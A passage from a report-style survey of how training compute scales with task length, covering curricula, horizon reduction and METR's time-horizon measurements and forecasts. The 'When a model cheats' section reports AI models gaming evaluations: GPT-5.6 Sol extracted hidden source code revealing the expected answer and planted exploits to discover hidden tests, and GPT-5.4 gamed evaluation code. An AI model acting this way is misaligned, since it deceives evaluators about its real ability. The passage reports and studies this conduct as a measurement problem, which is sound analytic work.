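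*R-Horizon* (2025) similarly joins existing problems into dependent sequences, and uses reinforcement learning to train models on varying numbers of problems. The paper reports that this training also improved how models divided their thinking among the problems. A model working through a sequence can think too long about the first problem and have too little left for the last, which can't happen with a single problem.

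### How a curriculum removes the exponential

Motwani and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed to train at full length with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the length of the chain, while the number needed with a curriculum grows only as a power of the length.

Suppose an untrained model gets each link of a chain right half the time, so it completes a chain of H links once in 2^H attempts. A curriculum starts with one link, where half the attempts succeed. Once training has made that link reliable, the developer adds a second. Success now depends mostly on the new link, so nearly half the attempts succeed again. The reward still depends only on the final answer, but at each stage it works almost like a reward for the newest link. This is why Motwani and colleagues compare the training signal to that of dense rewards, which grade every step.

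The table below assumes that the curriculum has raised every earlier link to 95% when the last one arrives.

| Links in the chain | Average attempts to first success, training at full length | Average attempts to first success, last stage of the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 5.3 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 321 |

As the last row shows, the number of attempts still grows exponentially if the earlier links stay at 95%, though far more slowly. The argument therefore depends on the error rate per link falling as the chain gets longer. At 99% per link, the 100-link chain takes about five attempts. Higher reliability takes more training at each stage, but the theorem's advantage holds as long as that extra training grows only as a power of the length. The model in the experiment was far less reliable than this. Its 9.8% accuracy on five problems corresponds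 to about 63% per problem, and at that rate it would solve a ten-problem chain about once in a hundred attempts.

Even when the condition holds, the exponent depends on the developer's schedule for lengthening the task. Suppose every stage takes the same number of attempts and compute is proportional to the number of links attempted. Reaching length H by adding one link per stage takes 1 + 2 + 3 + … + H units of compute, which grows as the square of H. Doubling the length at each stage takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + H units, which is less than 2H. For 64 links, the first schedule takes 2,080 units and the second takes 127. A researcher who measured training compute against length would find an exponent near 2 with the first schedule and near 1 with the second, for the same model and task. Doubling works only if a model that can handle one length succeeds reasonably often at twice that length.

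Landmarks have a similar effect to a curriculum. In a synthetic task in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of episodes an agent needed to succeed grew exponentially with length. Once landmarks divided the path, the longest stretch between them determined how many episodes the agent needed. With two choices at each step, a 20-step path has about a million possible sequences, but four stretches of five steps have only 32 each, or 128 in all. When the landmarks failed and stretches merged, the number of episodes quickly returned to the exponential curve.

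### When more data stops helping

Exploration cannot explain every failure on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour, so it doesn't have to wait for a lucky first success. They used four hard tasks with simulated robots: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, getting a humanoid robot through a giant maze, and solving two versions of a button puzzle called Lights Out. For each task, they recorded up to a billion transitions, or single steps of behaviour, about a thousand times the usual amount.

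Park and colleagues trained four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. Networks with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than the originals, did better on some tasks but did not master them. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted behaviour, so Park and colleagues did not think the data caused the failures. The main comparison varied the amount of data but trained every method for 5 million steps, so it is not a scaling law for training compute. In a separate check, they changed the number of training steps, but this did not improve performance substantially.

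Park and colleagues suspected that the long horizon was the cause, and tested this with a task they call a combination lock. The agent moves along a row of states and chooses between two actions in each. The correct action moves it forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. It loses one point per step until it reaches the end. They varied the number of states from 256 to 4,096 and compared two versions of an algorithm that learns to predict the total future reward of each action. The one-step version corrects each prediction using the prediction for the next state, so errors near the goal pass back along the whole row. The 64-step version adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on another prediction. In a lock with 4,096 states, this reduces the number of links in the chain of predictions from about 4,096 to 64.

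The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew longer, and its errors increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates gave little or no improvement. Both versions have to memorise more correct actions when the lock is longer, so the difference between them comes from the chain of predictions.

The structure of the lock explains why such errors do so much harm. A wrong action at the tenth state adds ten steps, because the agent has to repeat what it has done, while a wrong action at the first state adds only one. With 4,096 states, the agent at the start must distinguish an action that leaves 4,095 steps from one that leaves 4,096, so an error of a tenth of a percent in either prediction can reverse its choice. The difference between the two actions is therefore smallest at the start, where the prediction errors are largest. Choosing correctly there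 saves only one step, but the agent has to get every choice right to reach the end.

The noise in the digit experiment was random, so averaging over more interactions removed it. The errors in Park's lock, however, are a bias that the method feeds back into its predictions, and more data does not average them away. If performance levels off at 40%, more data will never raise it to 50% on that curve. The question of how the data needed for 50% success grows with length then has no answer for that method, although it may have one for another.

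Shortening the horizon restored much of the scaling. Switching from one-step to multi-step predictions, while keeping the network size and the rest of the objective the same, improved results on many tasks. Dividing the policy into two levels helped on a different set of tasks, including the eight cubes. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA. Its upper level proposes several subgoals and picks the one with the highest predicted value, and its lower level chooses actions to reach that subgoal. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, but they did not reach 100% on every task, and in some cases more data made their results worse. Using two levels only shortens the chain of predictions, and Park and colleagues leave open how to extend the approach to tasks of any length.

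### What a shorter horizon gives up

Horizon reduction can remove information that the best behaviour depends on. An agent that commits to five actions at once cannot react to what happens after the first. This matters little in Sudoku, where nothing changes unless the player changes it, but a web page may not load as the agent expected. WisPaper makes the related point that the results of Kim and colleagues are strongest in deterministic games with answers that are easy to check.

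Multi-step predictions have a different weakness, because the estimated value of an action depends partly on what the recorded agent did next, and that agent may have behaved badly. If a robot picked up the right cube and then wandered for 60 steps, a 64-step calculation makes picking up the cube look worse than it was. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces one source of error but adds another, and the best length depends on the data.

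An agent also has to learn where to divide a task. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning failed to teach language models useful bundles of actions when it let them choose the length freely. The paper's method, SPACE, takes the boundaries from a library of skills during training and doesn't need the library afterwards. On two text-based tests, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it matched the final performance of the strongest competing method in 26.6% of the training steps. If each step takes the same compute in both methods, that is an almost fourfold reduction in compute. The paper did not measure how the reduction changes with task length, so it could be a constant factor or grow as tasks get longer.

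Some methods change how many turns the agent may take without changing the task. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi and colleagues (2026) started with short interactions and gradually allowed longer ones, to keep training stable while the agent learned to explore. *Elastic Horizon* reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, allowing 50 turns throughout training helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

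Too small a text allowance can be just as damaging. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the allowance of a 9-billion-parameter search agent from 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 64,000, with all other settings fixed. The share of valid answers fell from 99.88% to 66.97%. Many searches reached the limit before they finished, and during training the agent responded by writing less and using its tools less. An experiment that lengthened the task without raising the allowance would therefore mix the effect of added difficulty with the effect of cutting attempts short.

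### What changes along with length

Many comparisons change the training data along with the length. In the workflow study, 800 example actions make up 200 four-step workflows but only 50 sixteen-step ones, so a model trained on the longer workflows sees a quarter as many separate tasks. Keeping the number of workflows the same would instead give it four times as many actions. Neither choice isolates length, and the study reports that its results do not support a controlled ranking of how efficiently models learn. Longer workflows also gave the model more accumulated material to keep track of, and this could not be separated from the number of steps.

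The same difficulty affects agents that learn by imitating a stronger model. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line. Training on longer records of the stronger model's work made these agents more reliable, but the gains diminished beyond an intermediate length. The paper's explanation is that short records hide the connections between distant decisions, while long ones make what the agent learns less precise. If that is right, the best training records may be shorter than the tasks the agent will face, and a developer gains little by just collecting the longest ones.

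### Predictable curves for a fixed set of tasks

Reinforcement learning on language models can follow a fairly regular curve when the tasks stay the same. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted the share of problems a model solves with the formula

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C is training compute and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how sharply the score rises. They found this S-shaped curve more stable than a power law when they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They measured the score on 1,000 problems held out from training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, reports that the whole study used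 more than 400,000 GPU-hours and that the curve also held in each domain when models trained on maths and code together.

The curve has been harder to use for forecasting elsewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a simpler formula in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the measured range almost perfectly and predicted maths scores well up to twice the compute used in the fit, but their predictions varied more for coding and planning.

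Extrapolating by a factor of two is not enough to choose between the formulas. Suppose we draw the simpler formula through two points, at half of C_mid and at twice C_mid, on an S-curve that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80% and a B of 1. At twice the larger budget, the S-curve gives 68% and the simpler formula 70%. At 50 times the larger budget, the S-curve gives 79% and the simpler formula 116%, which is impossible. Someone planning for much longer tasks would probably need to extrapolate much further than a factor of two.

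These curves also don't directly show the effect of length, because the mix of tasks was fixed, but they suggest what length could change. If longer tasks only raised C_mid, reaching the same score would take more compute but would still be possible. If longer tasks lowered A, no amount of further training with that method would reach the old score. Park's results look more like a lower A, though they come from robots learning from recorded data.

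### Has anyone tested the affine law at this scale?

These studies did not measure the training compute needed to reach the same success rate at many different lengths, so they neither confirm nor contradict the affine law. Kim and colleagues show that direct training can collapse as the number of actions grows, which an affine law would not predict. But that law covers only the noise from credit assignment. The collapse shows that longer tasks bring other problems, but it does not show whether the credit-assignment part still grows in proportion to length.

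Theory also gives reason to doubt that the same constants would carry over. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, the noise in the training signal depends on how an agent's actions are correlated, the baseline the algorithm subtracts and the sequences of actions the agent produces, so it does not follow "a universal horizon-only multiplier". The digit task allowed one because its images were independent. *The Horizon Gap* likewise concludes that there is not yet a predictive theory of how agents deteriorate on long tasks.

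The chained maths problems come closest to the missing measurement. Before training, the model solved 35% of two-problem chains. It solved 38% of three-problem chains after three stages of the curriculum, or 600 training steps. It solved 20% of three-problem chains before training and 19% of four-problem chains after all five stages, or 1,000 steps. Adding one problem while keeping the success rate roughly constant therefore took about 600 steps in the first case and 1,000 or slightly more in the second. Two points are too few to tell a straight line from a square or an exponential, and a training step uses more compute on longer chains. The same model did not improve at all when it was trained with as much compute on chains of randomly mixed lengths, so that method does not provide even two points.

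## Do observed time horizons follow training compute?

Developers of large models have used more and more compute since 2019, and METR has measured how long a task many of their models can complete. These time horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), a ratio of almost ten thousand to one, compared with 256 to one in the digit experiment. These results don't by themselves establish a scaling law for compute, because METR plots time horizons against release dates, and compute was only one of several things that grew between releases.

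### From timed tasks to a trend

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. For the original measurements, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

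An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^κ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and κ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any κ. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a κ of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

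Kwa and colleagues found the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. A straight line on this graph means that the horizon grows by the same factor every year. The fit doesn't use compute, so a model with a given horizon and release date would appear at the same point even if its developer had used ten times as much compute to train it.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The table compares the doubling times from the two versions.

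| Models released since | Original tasks (days) | Time Horizon 1.1 (days) | Growth per year in the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

METR did not retest the pre-2023 models, so the newer figure for the whole period relies on their old estimates. The choice of starting date changes the estimated yearly growth by a factor of almost five. When Kwa and colleagues first noticed the faster recent trend, they had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven frontier models.

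Later results changed the trend little. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier ones by less. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023 in a results file covering 26 models up to April 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

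The slope of the trend is better established than the horizon of any one model. A task set that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons together, which moves the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%. It is harder to work out how much of the slope comes from compute.

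### A model in which compute drives everything

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker give the most explicit answer in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They observe that the time horizon and the compute spent on research and development have both grown at roughly constant rates. They reconstruct OpenAI's compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and convert dollars into arithmetic operations, which they admit involves guesswork. On a logarithmic graph, the lines for compute and the time horizon have nearly the same slope.

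Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. If a new method gives the same result with half the compute, A doubles. The product A·C is the effective compute. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that a developer spends on experiments, λ sets how much the experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so A ends up growing λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, then

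growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ is the exponent that relates the horizon to training compute when algorithms stay the same. Both growth rates have been constant, so γ must have been constant too, which requires F to be a power law. The horizon then grows as (A·C)^γ.

In this model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon. That conclusion depends on the second equation, in which only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more compute. If human researchers are added to the equation, they roughly calculate that halving the growth rate of compute alone would cut the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

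### Why two straight lines don't give an exponent

Without an assumption of this kind, the two trends cannot show what compute does. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Suppose the horizon depends on training compute and on everything else: log Y = constant + γ·log C + m, where m stands for the contribution of everything else.
2. Suppose log C rises by a steady amount g each year, and m by a steady amount r.
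3. Then log Y rises by γg + r each year, which gives a straight line against time.
4. A graph of log Y against log C is also a straight line, and its slope is γ + r/g.

Fitting that last line gives the sum γ + r/g but doesn't show how much of it is γ. More years of data on the same lines don't help, because they give the same sum.

If the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and training compute grows by a factor of 4.5, the slope of the horizon against compute is 0.86. The compute figure is the middle of the range that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Every row in the table below reproduces both trends exactly. The γ value of 0.454 is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate.

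| Exponent γ | What drives the rest of the growth | Compute for a horizon ten times longer, same methods | Yearly growth in the horizon if the growth rate of compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Methods, independent of compute | No amount is enough | 3.6 times |
| 0.454 | Methods, independent of compute | 160 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.454 | Methods, which improve as compute grows | 160 times | 1.9 times |
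| 0.86 | Nothing | 15 times | 1.9 times |

Two questions get confused here: how much training compute a longer task requires, and what happens when investment slows. Patel asked the first, and the answer depends on γ. A forecaster asking the second also needs to know whether methods would keep improving without that investment. If compute drives methods, a slowdown has the same effect with an exponent of 0.454 as it otherwise would with 0.86, but the compute needed for a horizon ten times longer differs between the two exponents by a factor of more than ten.

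### Fitting length to compute directly

A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It found an exponent of 0.694, so models with ten times the compute had about five times the task length. For GPT models alone, the exponent was 0.509, or about 3.2 times the task length for ten times the compute. This fit was better but used only four points.

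The two lines give increasingly different estimates as they are extrapolated. For a horizon a thousand times longer, the line through all the models implies about 21,000 times as much compute, and the line through the GPT models about 780,000 times. The estimate also depends on which variable is predicted from the other. The published line predicts horizon from compute, and inverting it implies that a horizon ten times longer needs 28 times the compute. Given the post's R² of 0.73, predicting compute from horizon on the same points would give an exponent of 1.05, or 11 times the compute.

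The author recognises that neither exponent isolates the effect of compute. Qwen2 72B and GPT-3.5 used roughly the same training compute, but Qwen2 had a much longer horizon, presumably because it came later and used better methods. The author was surprised that task length correlated better with release date than with compute. The four steps above explain why this could happen even if compute matters a great deal, since release date tracks everything that improved over time, including compute. One reply also suggested that the correlation was weak partly because METR selects frontier models. If developers trained well-designed models of many sizes, compute would vary more at any one date, and its effect would be easier to see.

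At least four things besides compute changed between 2019 and 2026:

- Algorithms and training data improved, so the same compute went further.
- From 2024, developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Another reply to the post pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both had such training, lie above a line through the older GPT models.
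- Scaffolding changed. This is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, and METR chooses it separately for each model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* mentions, for example, that METR modified its usual scaffold slightly for o1.
- Models began to use much more inference compute on each task.

Scaffolding alone can noticeably change a measured horizon. When METR moved its tests to different software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and METR thinks a difference in scaffolding probably caused the drop.

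Kwa and colleagues saw the combined effect of such changes in a sample of failed attempts. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, a reasoning model from 2024, only 2 of 32 did. According to the earlier formula with repairs, better recovery from errors can lengthen a horizon a great deal. But o1 differed from GPT-4 in several ways at once, so we can't tell from this comparison whether its better recovery came from compute, reinforcement learning or something else.

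### Models built with the same methods

The effect of compute is easier to isolate among models that a developer trained at different sizes using the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues did this for two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than usual. They fitted one exponent to all 30 points, with a separate coefficient for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared exponent explained 91% of the remaining variation.

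The lines flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied within the family. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues calculated the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. The share of variation explained rose to 95%, and the exponent γ was about 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times longer.

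This is better evidence about γ than any regression across unrelated models, and it suggests that compute alone accounts for about half of the slope of 0.86. But it comes from only two model families, both from before reinforcement learning was used heavily. Some flattening also remained after the correction, and a more flexible curve, in which the exponent falls as compute grows, fitted slightly better. As Whitfill and colleagues point out, a constant γ is compatible with many theoretical models, so the test does not support their assumption that compute drives algorithmic progress.

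The data only loosely constrain their estimate of algorithmic progress. If γ is 0.454, algorithms must have improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year to produce the observed trend in horizons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 37.

An exponent of 0.454 means that the compute needed grows as the horizon to the power of 2.2. This is faster than in the digit experiment, where compute grew at most in proportion to length, but Hilton and colleagues lengthened the span of credit without changing the task. In METR's set, the longer tasks usually require harder work as well as more of it, and the larger Llama and Qwen models did not get their extra compute from training on longer tasks. The 2.2 exponent therefore describes how much more general training a model needs before it can do longer tasks. That is close to what Patel asked, but it doesn't measure the compute needed to train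 on month-long tasks themselves.

### If compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. They took OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. They forecast that a model with a 50% horizon of one working month would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation suggests. For an 80% horizon of one month, the delay is seven years.

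The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves two years from now, a milestone that was three years away takes four years, a delay of one, and one that was six years away takes ten, a delay of four. If the exponent also falls as compute grows, the delays get longer still. With the more flexible curve, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

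These dates depend on the assumption that better algorithms require more compute. If algorithms kept improving independently of compute, as in the second row of the table above, a slowdown in compute growth would slow the trend much less.

### Faster horizons without faster compute

The acceleration since 2024 is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. A doubling time of 89 days is 2.2 times as fast as one of 197 days, so compute growth would have had to rise from 4.5 times a year to about 28 times. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI show no such change and stay close to a straight line up to 2025.

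One explanation is that developers gave a larger share of compute to the kind of training that improved models more. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of one model's training compute and pretraining uses the rest. In the next model, pretraining compute stays the same, and reinforcement learning uses as much as pretraining. Compute for reinforcement learning has grown 99-fold, but the total has only about doubled. A graph of the horizon against total compute would show a sudden rise for very little extra compute.

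A shift like this can happen only once, because the compute used for reinforcement learning cannot grow faster than the total compute budget for long. Some forecasters therefore expect growth to return to its older rate. If the horizon doubled every 89 days for two years and then every 197 days again, it would stay about 23 times longer than on the old trend. The faster period would raise the law's coefficient without changing its exponent. METR's results up to April 2026 showed no clear sign of growth returning to the older rate.

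Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for a more recent study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research but considered this figure very uncertain.

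These scores come from an index of many benchmarks, not from time horizons, and the index favours tasks that are easy to check. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that, with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once at Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the same rate as before. Still, if METR is right, research done by AI has become an important input that Whitfill and colleagues' second equation leaves out. That research might itself depend on compute, since AI assistants need inference compute to run, but then training compute would be the wrong quantity to plot time horizons against.

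### Effective compute or calendar time?

Forecasters disagree about whether to plot time horizons against compute or time. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, one commenter objected to using effective compute and preferred to fit METR's horizons with a straight line against time. The commenter agreed that the line would break if investment stopped completely or AI greatly accelerated research, but expected it to hold until then.

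The commenter drew a comparison with computer chips, and thought that predicting Moore's law in 1990 from the industry's revenue and investment would have worked badly. In a quick analysis of data up to about 2010, cumulative investment fitted better than yearly investment, and calendar time fitted slightly better still. The commenter suggested that some progress has to happen in sequence regardless of funding, and that the forces speeding progress up and slowing it down roughly cancel out unless one becomes very large.

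Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment would not at least bend the line if a massive one would break it. That objection is strong, because it is hard to see why a smaller change would have no effect. A third thought the comparison with chips was misleading, because chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making them, whereas the length of task a model can handle should depend on the scale of its training inputs.

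So far, using calendar time or effective compute makes little difference to the fit, because effective compute has grown at a fairly steady rate and its logarithm is nearly a straight line in time. Calendar time is a reasonable guide as long as investment keeps growing as it has, but a developer cannot use it to work out how much compute a longer task needs. Effective compute is closer to the right variable, but nobody can observe its algorithmic part directly. If a forecaster infers that part from the growth in horizons, as Whitfill and colleagues do when they estimate algorithmic progress, plotting the same horizons against effective compute will give a good fit by construction.

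### The missing data on closed models

The companies that build the most capable models rarely publish how much compute they used. The forum post had no estimates for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Claude 4 models, the models needed to tell whether the relation changed after 2024. One reader asked o3 to guess the figures for OpenAI's models, but admitted that this did not really make sense.

To test the explanation based on reinforcement learning, researchers would need separate compute figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, not just a single total. Counting operations can also understate the resources used for reinforcement learning, which tends to leave chips idle more of the time than pretraining does. A developer may devote half of its chips to reinforcement learning but record much less than half of its operations there. Some horizon measurements are missing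 too. After its May 2026 update, METR's public list still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR saw data on compute and training at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

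## How do the task set and the scoring change the measured horizon?

Even with complete compute figures, the relation between compute and time horizon would be uncertain, because the horizon is an estimate from a few hundred tasks. It depends on what METR counts as a success, which curve it fits and which tasks it includes. For the strongest models, one of these choices can change the estimate by more than a year of progress.

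### When a model cheats

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different horizons, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to discover the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same software.

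| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Suppose ten runs on 16-hour tasks produce three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. The success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. If these runs alone determined the horizon, a logistic curve with a slope κ of 0.86 would put it at 6, 16 or 43 hours, respectively.

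All three rules can mislead. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it removes a run that would otherwise have failed, if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, discarding runs also left no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

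The horizon measured under the standard rule also depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR says it uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. Any cheating they miss counts as success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a change in wording could change a model's horizon without changing its ability.

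The effect of counting cheating as success varies by model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news report, gives GPT-5.4's horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts as success. If those figures are right, counting cheating multiplied the horizon by 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by about 24 or more for GPT-5.6 Sol.

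### The curve through the results

Until March 2026, METR's software made its logistic curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). The software should have chosen the horizon and slope that made the observed results most likely, but it also discouraged steep curves by subtracting a penalty equal to the square of the slope, a technique called regularization. METR then made the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, so it no longer has any practical effect.

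A fitted curve that is too flat overstates the 50% horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope κ of 0.9 reaches 50% at 9.3 hours, while one with a κ of 0.8 reaches it at 11.3 hours. Correcting the slope from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the horizon by 18%. For a weak model that solves 20% of two-hour tasks, the same correction lengthens the horizon from 21 minutes to 26. This is consistent with METR's actual correction, which affected recent models most.

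Failures on easy tasks can also flatten the fitted curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there can make a flatter curve fit better. METR showed this by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. Although the model now had more successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

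METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on families of related tasks left out of the fit. A shared slope would simplify a scaling law, because the law's exponent would be the same at every success rate.

### Too few long tasks

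Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set take people eight hours or more, and five take 16 hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this shortage of long tasks with measured times as a reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

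Suppose an idealised set has seven tasks for every doubling of length, up to some longest task, and κ stays at 0.86. If the model's horizon is far below the longest task, solving one more task lengthens the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. If the horizon is near the longest task, each extra success lengthens it by more, because the set has few, if any, longer tasks for the model to fail.

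| Horizon before the extra successes | After one more success | After two more |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the longest task | 1.10 times as long | 1.22 times |
| Equal to the longest task | 1.23 times | 1.55 times |
| Four times the longest task | 1.65 times | 3.7 times |

Seven tasks per doubling of task length is realistic. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, a span of two doublings, in METR's original set, even though the best models of 2025 had their horizons in that range.

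About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of this drop to RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because the model seems especially good at optimisation work.

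Errors in the task lengths probably make the longest horizons look longer than they are. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without a timed attempt fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky.

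METR tried two ways of correcting for this. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. Reasonable choices can therefore more than halve the 12-hour figure. But METR is very unsure of the noise correction and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

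### Which kinds of task?

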